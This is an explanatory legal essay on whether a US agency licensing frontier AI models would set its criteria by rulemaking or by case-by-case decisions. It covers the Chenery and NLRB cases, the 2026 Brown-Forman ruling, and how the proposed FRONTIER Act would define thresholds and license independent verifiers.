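# Setting License Criteria for Frontier AI by Rule or by Individual Decision

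## What a license criterion is and how an agency can make one

A license is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, federal agencies license nuclear reactors, aircraft, new drugs and radio stations. Since 2023, some researchers, legislators and company heads have proposed a license for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Such a license would need criteria, which are tests that an applicant or its model must meet before the agency grants permission. Congress could write those tests into the statute, but it often enacts a broad standard, such as "safe", and leaves an agency to decide what it means for a particular product. Administrative law, the body of law on how agencies act, gives the agency several ways to do that, which differ in speed, in who has a say, and in how much a developer can know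 about the criteria before it spends heavily on training a model.

### What the license would permit

Congress could require a developer to get a license before training a model (running the computation that produces it), before its own staff use the finished model, or before releasing it to outsiders. A developer can release a model by giving customers access through a website or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Gregory Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, would start licensing earlier, with the clusters of specialized chips used for training. In his example, Microsoft holds a license for its data center, and OpenAI applies for a license to train a model there, then for another to offer the model to customers.

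A license required only for release would leave gaps. Someone can steal a model before its release. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) added in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers often use models internally and have paid testers try them well before release, so it is hard in practice to separate development from deployment. They also noted that a license could apply to either the activity or the company.

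As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires any of these licenses. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the research institute LawAI reviewed the government's existing powers, from the Defense Production Act to export controls, and concluded that a comprehensive licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. Congress has not passed such legislation, though some 2026 proposals would let the government stop a model's release, including the Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

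Government review of AI models is currently voluntary. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

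Ten days later the government came closer to a licensing decision than the order would suggest. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access to them on June 12, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review of its national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). For those eighteen days the models' availability depended on the department's consent. But these were export restrictions on access by foreigners, not a general requirement that developers get permission before training or releasing a model.

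### What the proposals would have a license rest on

Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the research organization RAND, was an early advocate of licensing. Anderljung and colleagues quote his 2023 Senate testimony, in which he called for a licensing regime to keep "tools above a certain size with a certain level of capability" from circulating freely, and to demand "certain guarantees of security before they are deployed". Each of the three uses of "certain" stands in for a criterion that nobody had yet written. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that included licensing for advanced models. Three years later the same two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

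In the licensing scheme that Anderljung and colleagues described, a developer would get and keep a license to deploy a model by demonstrating compliance with specified safety standards. These would include tests for dangerous capabilities, scrutiny by outside experts, safeguards matched to the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. A license to develop a model might instead depend on security against theft and on a risk assessment before each new training run. They would have reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They worried that requirements set too early would become hard to change, and wanted technically informed processes to update them regularly.

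Smith's list is similar: information security, rigorous evaluations, and monitoring of the deployed model. He warned that underspecified requirements could leave critical gaps, while sprawling ones could entrench a few large companies. He thought speed might be the most important attribute in a regulator.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a different design, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The regulator writes a list of requirements for each model while it is still in training, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each requirement. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. The report also names the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, as public supporters of approval before release.

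These authors largely agree on subject matter, and almost any license would involve dangerous capabilities, security and safeguards. They disagree about how general the requirements should be. This matters for administrative law because a common set of standards, which Anderljung and colleagues favored, suits an agency that makes rules in advance, while a list written for one model at a time leaves much more to the individual decision. *Certified Safe* itself describes writing a specific and comprehensive list as a major obstacle to its scheme.

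### A sample criterion and its open terms

Suppose an agency refused to license any model that gives an untrained person material help in making a biological weapon, unless the model's safeguards are adequate. Few people would object to this criterion, but an engineer trying to determine whether a model met it would get stuck almost immediately.

The term "untrained person" covers a clerk who has studied no science since school, a second-year biology student, and a chemist who has never grown a virus. A model might be useless to the clerk but a real help to the chemist, so whom the evaluators recruit for their trial may determine the result.

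Whether a model gives "material help" depends on what it is compared with. The baseline could be a search engine, a good library, or the AI models already on the market. If it is the models on the market, every license the agency grants raises the baseline for the next applicant, and a series of small improvements could pass where one large improvement would have failed. Someone also has to decide how much help is material. In a trial on a harmless stand-in procedure, volunteers with a search engine might complete 20 percent of the steps and volunteers with the model 30 percent. Someone would have to decide whether a gain of ten percentage points is material, and whether the answer changes if all of the gain is in written planning and none is at the laboratory bench.

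The word "adequate" also needs a definition. An agency might consider safeguards adequate if skilled testers fail to get around them in a hundred hours. A stricter agency might require them to work even after someone has downloaded the weights and retrained the model. A developer that publishes its weights would have great trouble meeting that standard.

Anderljung and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Their first example of a dangerous capability was "[a]llowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons". Read strictly, "new" excludes a model that explains how to make an existing weapon. They conceded that it was unclear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" should fall, and that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for regulatory use. A white paper can leave these questions open, but an agency has to decide the applications it receives.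 If it has not defined its terms beforehand, it will have to define them while deciding an application.

### Rules and orders

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the default procedures for federal agencies and divides most of their work into making rules and issuing orders. Its definitions are in section 551 of title 5 of the US Code, which the National Archives reprints as *Administrative Procedure Act*. A rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, and rulemaking is the process of making, amending or repealing one. An order is an agency's final disposition "in a matter other than rule making but including licensing", and adjudication is the process of making one.

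The words "but including licensing" settle how a license decision is classified. Licensing covers granting, refusing, renewing, suspending and revoking a license, and attaching conditions to it. A "license" includes any permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission", so the sponsors of an AI bill could not avoid the category by calling a license an authorization.

The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947), the government's early guide to the statute, gives the clearest explanation of why Congress drew the line this way. It describes rulemaking as essentially legislative, concerned with the future and argued mostly on policy. Adjudication concerns the rights and liabilities of particular parties and often involves sharp disputes about facts. The manual acknowledges that the distinction is not always clean.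 "Approval" appears in both sets of definitions, and setting future rates for a single named utility counts as rulemaking. But the manual places radio licenses and airman certificates clearly under adjudication, and a license to release an AI model belongs with them.

An agency's decision on a single license application is adjudication. The licensing statute determines how elaborate the procedure must be. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure, explains in its publication *Administrative Procedure Act* that a trial-type hearing is necessary only where a statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". The APA prescribes virtually no procedure for all other adjudication, which is by far the most common form of government action.

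That still doesn't settle where the criteria come from. According to the manual, when a person claims a benefit under existing law, the issue is whether he falls within "the established category of persons entitled to such benefits". In the sample case, someone has to establish the category of models that give no material help.

### Where the criteria can come from

The agency can fix a criterion in advance for all applicants by making a legislative rule, which binds the public and the agency much as a statute does. It needs authority from Congress and normally has to use notice and comment. According to the Department of Justice manual, the agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, gives interested people a chance to submit written data, views or arguments, considers what they send, and issues the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. The rule ordinarily takes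 effect no sooner than thirty days after publication. A rule on the sample criterion might define an untrained person as an adult with no university coursework in biology, and material help as a stated gain over a search engine in a stated kind of trial. A license proceeding would then mostly concern whether the model's results satisfy that numerical standard.

An agency can also start with only the statutory standard and define it case by case. For example, it might refuse the first application and explain in the order that a ten-point gain among biology students was material help. The next applicant might then argue that its four-point gain is different. After a dozen decisions, the standard has a fairly definite meaning, even though the agency never published that meaning as a rule. Most agencies use rulemaking to form future policy, according to ACUS, but they may also announce policy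 in the orders that decide cases. In the *Chenery* litigation of the 1940s, the Supreme Court left the choice largely to the agency.

Guidance is the remaining source. An agency may issue an interpretive rule, which explains what it thinks an existing statute or regulation means, or a policy statement, which tells the public how it expects to use its discretion. Neither requires notice and comment, so an agency can issue guidance quickly and revise it as evaluation methods improve. But guidance is not binding on its own. If the staff announced that they would generally treat biology students as untrained, an applicant could still argue that this was a mistake, and the agency would have to consider the argument. ACUS has remarked, however, that guidance is at times barely distinguishable in practice from rules that do require notice and comment. Guidance can also gain weight in court, because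 judges sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own unclear rule, within limits that the Supreme Court set in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019).

### What a court can do

A developer that loses before the agency will often sue, and so may a competitor or an advocacy group that thinks the agency was too lenient. Section 706 of the APA sets out the court's powers. If the judges find no legal error, they uphold the agency's action. They must set it aside if, among other grounds, the agency exceeded the authority Congress gave it, skipped a required procedure, or acted in a way that was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Under that last ground, the court checks whether the agency considered the relevant facts and gave a reasoned explanation. An agency would probably fail this check if it concluded that a model materially helps untrained people because a trial showed that it helped professional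 virologists. Courts routinely send a matter back to the agency, although section 706 doesn't mention this, and the agency must then explain itself better or decide again. A developer that wins in court therefore doesn't usually get a license right away. The court can also compel an agency to act if it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed a decision, which matters to a company whose new model loses value every month. If a court sets aside a rule, the criterion can disappear for every applicant at once, whereas a successful challenge to a single refusal directly reopens only that application.

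## The agency's freedom to choose between rules and cases

An agency may usually refuse a license under a criterion it first announces in the refusal. The Supreme Court settled this in the 1940s, in a dispute over a utility company's stock, and lower courts have disagreed about the exceptions since. Suppose Congress makes a license depend on whether a model is "safe", and the first application arrives before the agency has written any rules. If the staff think the model gives too much help with biological weapons, the agency may usually refuse the license on that ground, even if the developer objects that nothing in force when it trained the model defined how much help was too much.

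### The Chenery decisions

The Federal Water Service Corporation, a holding company, needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganize. While the SEC reviewed its plans, the company's managers bought preferred stock on the open market, expecting to exchange it for more than 10 percent of the common stock in the new company. They hid nothing, and admitted that they wanted to protect their stake. The SEC would not approve the plan unless they surrendered those shares at cost plus dividends, although every other holder could convert preferred stock into common stock.

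The SEC reasoned that the managers were fiduciaries, people legally required to put others' interests first, and that the courts barred fiduciaries from such trades. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the courts had never gone so far, and it did not uphold the order, which had no other stated ground. The Court held that judges must evaluate an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave and cannot substitute better ones. The agency must also state those grounds clearly enough that nobody has to guess at them. The Supreme Court repeated the principle in 2025, in the e-cigarette case *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*.

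An AI agency would face this limit the first time a refusal was challenged in court. Suppose the agency refuses a license because a model helped biology students, and a court decides that the statute protects only against help to people with no training. The agency's lawyers could not defend the refusal by arguing that the model's safeguards were also weak, unless the agency's order had relied on that reason too. If it hadn't, the agency would have to take the application back and decide it again.

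Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote the 1943 opinion, agreed in a letter to Chief Justice Stone that a general SEC rule against such purchases would have created "a totally different situation" (Frankfurter 1943). He said he had conveyed this in the opinion only "by innuendo" because the SEC might have read a plainer statement as a hint to issue such a rule.

When the reorganized company asked the SEC to let the managers convert their stock, the SEC refused again, this time based on the statute's standards, which required a plan to be "fair and equitable" and not "detrimental to the public interest". It reasoned that managers who control a company's dividends, accounts and reorganization can push the share price down while they are buying. It conceded that these managers had acted in good faith but thought this made no difference, because the problem was the temptation and it would be practically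 impossible to prove that such purchases had been fair and harmless. The managers argued that the SEC could outlaw profits from such purchases only by a general rule for the future.

In the second *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the SEC. Justice Frank Murphy reasoned that the SEC had to grant or deny the application before it by order, applying the statute's standards whether or not it had spelled them out in a rule. If the SEC believed the proposal violated those standards, it would have been unjustified in approving it merely because no rule covered the matter. By the same reasoning, a gap in an AI licensing agency's regulations gives a developer no right to a license.

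Murphy preferred rules. An agency, unlike a court, can make law for the future, so it has less excuse for making it case by case, and he wrote that it should fill gaps in a statute by rule "as much as possible". But he refused to make this a requirement, because he thought an agency needs to decide case by case when it could not reasonably have foreseen a problem, when it knows too little about a problem to commit itself to a fixed rule, or when the cases are so technical and varied that no single rule would fit them all. He concluded that the choice "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". He accepted that a standard first announced in a case applies to past conduct, and weighed the harm of this against the harm of defeating the statute. Later courts have turned that balance into more detailed tests.

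Justice Robert Jackson dissented, joined by Frankfurter. Sixteen officers and directors had bought stock that no law, precedent or regulation forbade them to buy. The government was taking it from them at less than its value, while outsiders who had bought on the same day at the same price kept theirs. Jackson also objected to the Court's deference to the SEC's experience, which by his count the majority relied on in five places, while also stating that the SEC had never before dealt with managers trading during a reorganization.

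His deeper complaint was that the SEC had not announced a standard. The agency had said in a footnote to its order that a fixed rule might operate unfairly, and that it might treat other purchases differently. It therefore kept the power to confiscate stock in one case and overlook the same conduct in the next, for reasons that, Jackson wrote, "remain locked in its own breast". He thought people should live under "laws that they may ascertain and abide by". A developer would say much the same if it spent a very large sum on a training run and then learned from a refusal letter what "safe" means. Jackson lost, and the 1947 decision is still the law. But only seven justices took part, and his objection has recurred in nearly every later attempt to narrow the agency's choice.

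### Chenery's reasons and the sample criterion

Murphy's three situations are examples of when deciding case by case makes sense, and an agency doesn't have to prove that it is in one of them. They are still a fair guide to when that choice is easy to defend. Applying them leads to different conclusions for the sample criterion's three open terms: "untrained person", "material help" and "adequate" safeguards.

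Lack of foresight is a poor excuse for leaving most of the criterion to individual decisions. Researchers and legislators have discussed AI help with biological weapons for years, and anyone who reads the criterion closely can see that somebody will have to define "untrained". The excuse is stronger when a model does something the drafters never pictured. For example, a model might teach its user no biology but write the emails that persuade a contract laboratory to do the difficult steps. The user would be as ignorant as before but much closer to a weapon. If the agency had defined material help as a gain in the user's own test scores, that definition would not cover this kind of help, but the 1947 decision would allow the agency to address it in an individual case.

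The best argument for starting with cases is the agency's inexperience. In its first year, nobody there will know how a ten-point gain on a harmless stand-in procedure relates to the chance of an actual attack, so a number in a regulation would suggest more knowledge than the agency has. This argument weakens as the agency decides more cases. After a dozen decisions, the agency either knows what it regards as material or has been deciding without a standard, which was Jackson's charge. Citing inexperience to justify the method also sits in some tension with claiming expertise to defend the result. The agency can ease that tension by stating in each order what the evidence established and what remained a guess.

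Some of the criterion's terms vary between applicants more than others. The definition of an untrained person has no reason to change from one applicant to the next; if anything, it should stay the same so that the agency can compare results. Much the same is true of the baseline against which the agency measures a model's help. Safeguards do vary. A filter that works on a company's own servers protects nothing once someone has downloaded the weights, and a developer that sells access to twenty vetted laboratories presents a different risk from one with a hundred million customers. An agency could reasonably say that a general rule on safeguards would be either too vague to help or wrong for many applicants.

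The 1947 decision would let the agency develop the whole criterion through cases, but its reasoning supports doing so much better for "adequate" than for "untrained person".

### Rules announced for other people's cases

The limits on an agency's freedom to choose are harder to define. The Supreme Court came closest to defining them in two cases about the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which oversees union elections and has long made most of its policy by deciding disputes.

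In *Excelsior Underwear* (1966), the NLRB announced that employers must give unions the names and addresses of employees eligible to vote in an election. It applied this requirement only to later elections, not to the companies in the case. Wyman-Gordon, an employer in one of those later elections, refused to hand over its list. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the company in 1968, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision, as Bloomberg Government's *Court Skepticism Over NLRB Labor Policy Power Set to Spread* recounts.

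*NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969) produced no majority opinion. Six of the nine justices thought that the NLRB had made a rule in *Excelsior* without following the procedure for making rules, but seven voted to enforce the order against Wyman-Gordon. Four of the six voted to enforce it because the NLRB had also directed the company, in its own case, to produce the list, and they considered that direction valid whatever the status of *Excelsior*. Three more justices voted to enforce it because they saw nothing wrong with *Excelsior*. The two dissenters would have ruled for the company because the NLRB had not followed the procedure. One of them, Justice William Douglas, wrote that an agency is "not adjudicating when it is making a rule to fit future cases".

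An AI agency that wants a criterion to bind only future applicants should make it by notice and comment. Suppose it licenses a model with a twelve-point gain and declares in the same order that a ten-point gain will be disqualifying from next January. The agency may mean to be considerate to an applicant that had no warning, but it would be repeating the NLRB's mistake in *Excelsior*.

*NLRB v. Bell Aerospace Co.* (1974) was more favorable to agencies. A union wanted to represent the buyers in a company's purchasing department, and the company said that they were managers, whom the labor statute excludes. The Second Circuit ruled that the NLRB had treated such buyers as managers for so long that it could change course only by making a rule. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the NLRB was free to announce "new principles" while deciding a case, and he left it to the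 agency, at least initially, to choose whether to proceed by rule or by case. Like Murphy, he relied on the variety of cases. Buyers' duties varied so much between companies that he doubted a general standard would have more than marginal utility, which gave the NLRB good reason to go slowly and look at each job.

Powell wrote, however, that there might be situations in which relying on adjudication would be an abuse of discretion or a violation of the statute. He gave no examples, and litigants have been proposing them for half a century.

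### Two attempts to force a rule

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, made the boldest early use of that reservation in *Ford Motor Co. v. FTC* (1981). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had found that an Oregon car dealer cheated customers whose cars it repossessed by crediting them with a low wholesale value and keeping what it gained by reselling at retail. The practice was common in the trade, and the FTC was already considering a rule on credit practices. The court set aside the FTC's order against the dealer. It held that an agency could use a case to enforce existing law against a particular violator, but needed a rule to change the law and set widely applicable standards.

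Taken literally, that would have left the 1947 decision with little effect, since nearly every new principle changes the law slightly and applies to people outside the case. The Ninth Circuit soon narrowed its reading. In *Cities of Anaheim v. FERC* (1984) and later cases, it read *Ford* as barring agencies from using adjudication to get around rulemaking, as when an agency tries to amend a recently amended rule or bypass a rulemaking already under way. Even this narrower version could apply to an AI agency that proposed a ten-point threshold, received hostile comments, and then adopted the same number in a license decision while the proposal was still pending.

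A company can also petition the agency for a rule, a right that the APA gives to any interested person. In 2022 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, petitioned the SEC for rules on when a digital asset counts as a security, a question the SEC was answering through enforcement cases. The SEC refused in a few sentences. It disagreed that its existing rules were unworkable, and said that it had other priorities and wanted to learn from narrower projects first.

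In *Coinbase v. SEC* (2025), the Third Circuit found the SEC's refusal of Coinbase's rulemaking petition too conclusory to be reasoned decision-making and sent it back for a fuller explanation. But the court would not order the SEC to start a rulemaking, and it rejected Coinbase's argument that the agency's alleged change of policy on digital assets required one. AI developers could likewise petition a licensing agency to define "material help", and would probably get the same remedy. The agency could answer that it had decided only three applications and didn't yet know enough to write a rule, provided it explained why.

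### The Sixth Circuit and the Cemex standard

Until 2026, Powell's reservation posed little risk to an agency that decided real cases, explained its decisions and avoided issues covered by its own pending rulemakings. In March of that year, the Sixth Circuit ruled against the NLRB in a dispute that began at a bourbon distillery.

Under a test that the Supreme Court approved in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), the NLRB could order an employer to bargain with a union that had lost an election if the union had once had majority support and the employer's misconduct had made a fair new election unlikely. In *Cemex* (2023), the NLRB replaced this test with one that was easier to meet. If an employer's misconduct was bad enough to set the election aside, the NLRB would order the employer to bargain by default, without asking whether a new election could be fair.

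The distillery belonged to the Brown-Forman Corporation. When its managers learned that more than half the workers had probably signed union cards, they announced a raise of four dollars an hour. A week before the vote, they gave the employees bottles of bourbon. The union lost by 45 votes to 14. The NLRB found that the company had broken the law and ordered it to bargain, relying on *Cemex* and expressly not on *Gissel*.

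In the Sixth Circuit's *Brown-Forman Corp. v. NLRB* (2026), two of three judges agreed that the company had behaved unlawfully but refused to enforce the bargaining order. They did not decide whether the *Cemex* test was a good one. They objected that the NLRB had not developed it to resolve the dispute in *Cemex*. As the law firm Proskauer notes, the NLRB had already decided that the old *Gissel* standard was enough to settle that case. The new standard was therefore unnecessary, and the majority called it "rulemaking under the guise of an adjudication". The NLRB had rested its order against Brown-Forman on *Cemex* alone, and under the 1943 *Chenery* decision a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave.

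Judge David McKeague, writing for the majority, compared the NLRB to a football team that may choose to run or pass, but may not throw the ball forward once the runner has crossed the line of scrimmage. Judge Andre Mathis dissented, but by the majority's account he agreed that the agency was free to choose between rules and cases, and disagreed about how closely a court should review what it did after choosing.

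The majority based its rule on a strict reading of the older cases, and in places it read them too strictly. It took from the 1947 *Chenery* decision the idea that judges should ask whether an agency "derived its conclusions from the particular facts in the case". But Murphy's sentence also names the SEC's general experience with reorganizations and its informed view of what the statute required, and makes all three the guide for review. The majority also treated Powell's remark about marginal utility in *Bell Aerospace* as a description of when adjudication is proper, but Powell was explaining why the NLRB had a good reason to use it. *Wyman-Gordon* is firmer support, though the resemblance is incomplete. The NLRB did not apply its new rule to the companies in *Excelsior*, whereas in *Cemex* it applied the new test to the employer before it as an additional ground for its decision.

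The ruling also makes an agency's motive matter. On Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Shahriari-Parsa called the ruling perhaps the century's strongest attempt to limit lawmaking by adjudication, and identified its test as whether resolving the parties' dispute "motivated" the new rule. Motive is hard to examine when an agency has several members who may have voted for different reasons. It is easier to see whether the new standard changed the outcome, and courts may look for that in practice.

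The NLRB asked the full Sixth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that Congress had given it "vast latitude" to make policy through either rules or cases (Bloomberg Law, *NLRB Seeks Full Sixth Circuit Review of Decision Dampening Power*, 2026). The court declined on June 23 (Bonett and McGovern, *Cemex Bargaining Orders Survive Two Appeals But Cemex Fate Remains Insecure*, 2026). Other courts have avoided the question. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in the original *Cemex* case on April 21, and the D.C. Circuit upheld a similar one on June 10, both under the old *Gissel* test. On October 19 the Supreme Court declined to hear the cement company's appeal (Law360, *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*). That denial was not a ruling on the merits, and the Ninth Circuit had never ruled on the new standard.

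*Brown-Forman* is binding law in four states: Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The law firm Littler notes that the NLRB does not consider itself bound elsewhere and may keep applying *Cemex*. But employers in other circuits can now cite an appellate decision, and the NLRB's own commitment to making policy through cases may be weakening. In September 2026 its enlarged Republican majority overturned a precedent that had protected workers who lost their tempers on picket lines. The majority relied partly on procedural findings that could expose some of the NLRB's other precedents to challenge, according to Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions*.

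A court can also reject a standard made in a case because of its content. In July 2026 a divided D.C. Circuit panel rejected the NLRB's practice of shielding unions from removal after a business changes hands, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says NLRB 'Successor Bar' Conflicts With Labor Law*. The panel relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires courts to interpret statutes for themselves. The same reasoning would threaten a regulation with the same content just as much, so it gives an agency no reason to prefer either method.

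How far *Brown-Forman* would apply to an AI licensing agency is uncertain. The majority relied on the labor statute, which it read as limiting the NLRB, when it decides cases, to finding violations and undoing their effects. A licensing statute would tell the agency to grant or refuse applications, which is much closer to what the SEC did in *Chenery*. Suppose the agency refused to license a model because it gave biology students a ten-point gain, and explained why that gain was material on the evidence in the file. That decision would satisfy even the Sixth Circuit's version of the test, and the agency could cite it as precedent the following year.

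An agency takes a risk if it refuses a license because the developer's servers were easy to break into, then adds a discussion of how much biological help will disqualify other developers. The agency would not need that discussion to decide the application, and a later refusal that relied only on it would have the same weakness as the order against Brown-Forman. A careful agency would apply the new criterion in a case where it changes the result, and give a second, independent ground for the refusal whenever it has one. The NLRB's bargaining orders survived in the Ninth and D.C. Circuits because they had such a ground. Congress could also prevent the dispute by specifying in the license statute whether the agency must use rules or individual decisions.

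## How the 2026 federal bills would settle the choice

Congress can take away an agency's freedom to choose between rules and individual decisions, which the Supreme Court recognized in the 1947 *Chenery* decision. A statute can order an agency to make rules on listed subjects by a certain date. It can also set the criterion itself and leave the agency only to measure whether it is met. The 2026 AI bills are fairly specific about who could stop a dangerous model, but much vaguer about how that official would set the test for doing so.

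None of these bills is law, and any still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, so the wording may still change.

### Rules on a 180-day clock

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026), has the most detailed procedural provisions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led its introduction on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

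Section 3 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) begins with one sentence on procedure. The agency must make every regulation under the Act in accordance with section 553 of title 5, the APA's notice-and-comment provision. Taken alone, that sentence governs how the agency makes a regulation and doesn't say when it needs one. The deadlines that follow do that. They give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days from enactment to issue regulations on three subjects:

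- minimum requirements for "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk;
- the licensing and oversight of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that would check the largest developers' risk controls;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger new duties.

The proposal, the public comments and the final rule must all fit within each 180-day period, and the Secretary of Commerce must first appoint the Under Secretary. The bill specifies no consequence for missing a deadline, although someone could ask a court to compel the overdue rule.

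A delay in the licensing rule would matter much more than a delay in the minimum requirements. Large developers must publish a framework within a year of enactment whether or not the Under Secretary has issued the minimum requirements. But the largest developers need not hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that has room for a client, and no IVO can be licensed until the licensing rule is issued. Even if everything went to schedule, a developer could wait about eighteen months for its first independent assessment.

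The Under Secretary would have to review the framework regulations at least once a year and update them as necessary, again by notice and comment. The bill sets no such schedule for the IVO regulations.

### Thresholds that only go up

Congress would set the coverage thresholds itself. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" developer has, over the past three years, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The figures for a "very large" developer, the only kind that needs an IVO, are $5 billion and $10 billion.

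The Under Secretary could change these numbers by regulation, but only by raising them. The same subsection directs the official to choose levels that capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those instructions conflict, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose that in 2028 a company trains a model as capable as today's best with a tenth of the computation, and the total falls below 10²⁶. The Act would not cover the model, however much it helped with biological weapons, until Congress lowered the number.

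A change to a threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after publication, six times the APA's ordinary minimum. Such delays usually give companies time to prepare for new duties, but these thresholds could only rise, so every change would release companies from duties. The APA would normally let such a rule take effect at once. The delay makes more sense as a leftover from a draft in which the thresholds could also fall, though the bill's text contains no explanation.

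### A license for the assessor

The FRONTIER Act would license IVOs, not models or developers. Large developers would have to file an annual statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, and could not operate a frontier model without one, but the Under Secretary would have no power to reject the statement because a model is unsafe.

An applicant for an IVO license submits a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods for judging a developer and explains how it will keep them up to date. The regulations must list the findings the Under Secretary has to make before granting a license, including that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The regulations must also list findings that require revocation. An IVO would lose its license if its plan was materially misleading,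 it departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, or a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. The last ground would not apply if the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

Another finding that requires revocation is that "evolution of technology renders the IVO's methods obsolete". The regulation would fix the consequence of obsolescence in advance, but whether an IVO's methods are obsolete would be decided case by case. This is a clever way to make the rule last, because the Under Secretary would not have to amend it every time evaluators found a better test. But an IVO facing revocation would dispute the finding, and if it lost, its clients would need a new assessor. The bill leaves the deadline for finding one to the regulations.

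Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that backs the bill, defended this design in a press release reposted by Capitol Releases: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could also weaken verification, since a developer chooses its own IVO and would have reason to prefer a lenient one. The bill's safeguards against this are its conflict-of-interest rules and the prospect of revocation.

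### The sample criterion under the FRONTIER Act

Under the July bill, no official would apply the sample criterion as a condition of releasing a model. The criterion's content would appear in several other places, and Congress would have settled some of the terms it leaves open.

The bill settles the baseline most clearly. It defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident by providing assistance with a biological weapon, if that assistance is not publicly available. It excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Evaluators would therefore compare the model's information with what people can find through a search engine or in a library, and a developer could not defend a dangerous answer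 by showing that earlier chatbots also gave it. That would stop the baseline from rising with each new release. The wording leaves some room for argument, because the exclusion covers "information" while the main definition refers to "assistance". Patiently coaching someone through a failed experiment is assistance, and a developer might say that it is already publicly available if an older model provides it.

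The definition does not mention the user's training, so help for a professional virologist counts if it could contribute to a large enough attack. Whether a model helps novices would still matter as evidence, since there are many more novices than virologists. But the agency wouldn't have to decide whether a second-year biology student is untrained.

The bill replaces the standard of "adequate" safeguards with a balancing test. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A ten-point gain might then be tolerable in a model that is expected to speed up vaccine research but unacceptable in one that mostly writes advertisements. Such a test is hard to state as a number in a regulation because the cases vary too much, which is the reason Justice Murphy gave in 1947. The bill would have a private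 IVO make the judgment at least every six months.

It is doubtful that the Under Secretary could still impose a ten-point limit by rule. The bill allows regulations on "minimum requirements for assessments", which would easily cover the design of a trial, including who the volunteers are and what they may consult. Authority to set a pass mark is more doubtful, because Congress would already have defined the acceptable level of risk as a balance. The framework regulations are also an uncertain basis, because the framework has to identify the risk thresholds "utilized by such developer", which suggests that the developer picks the number. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow". A developer challenging the limit would quote that description, although a court would start from the text of the statute.

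The Under Secretary could get much of the same result without a binding rule. The bill makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. An IVO cannot be guilty of willful misconduct if it followed the Act and all applicable "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" of the Under Secretary. If the Under Secretary recommended that IVOs treat a ten-point gain as a serious deficiency, an IVO that ignored the recommendation would lose this automatic defense, and few would take that risk for a client.

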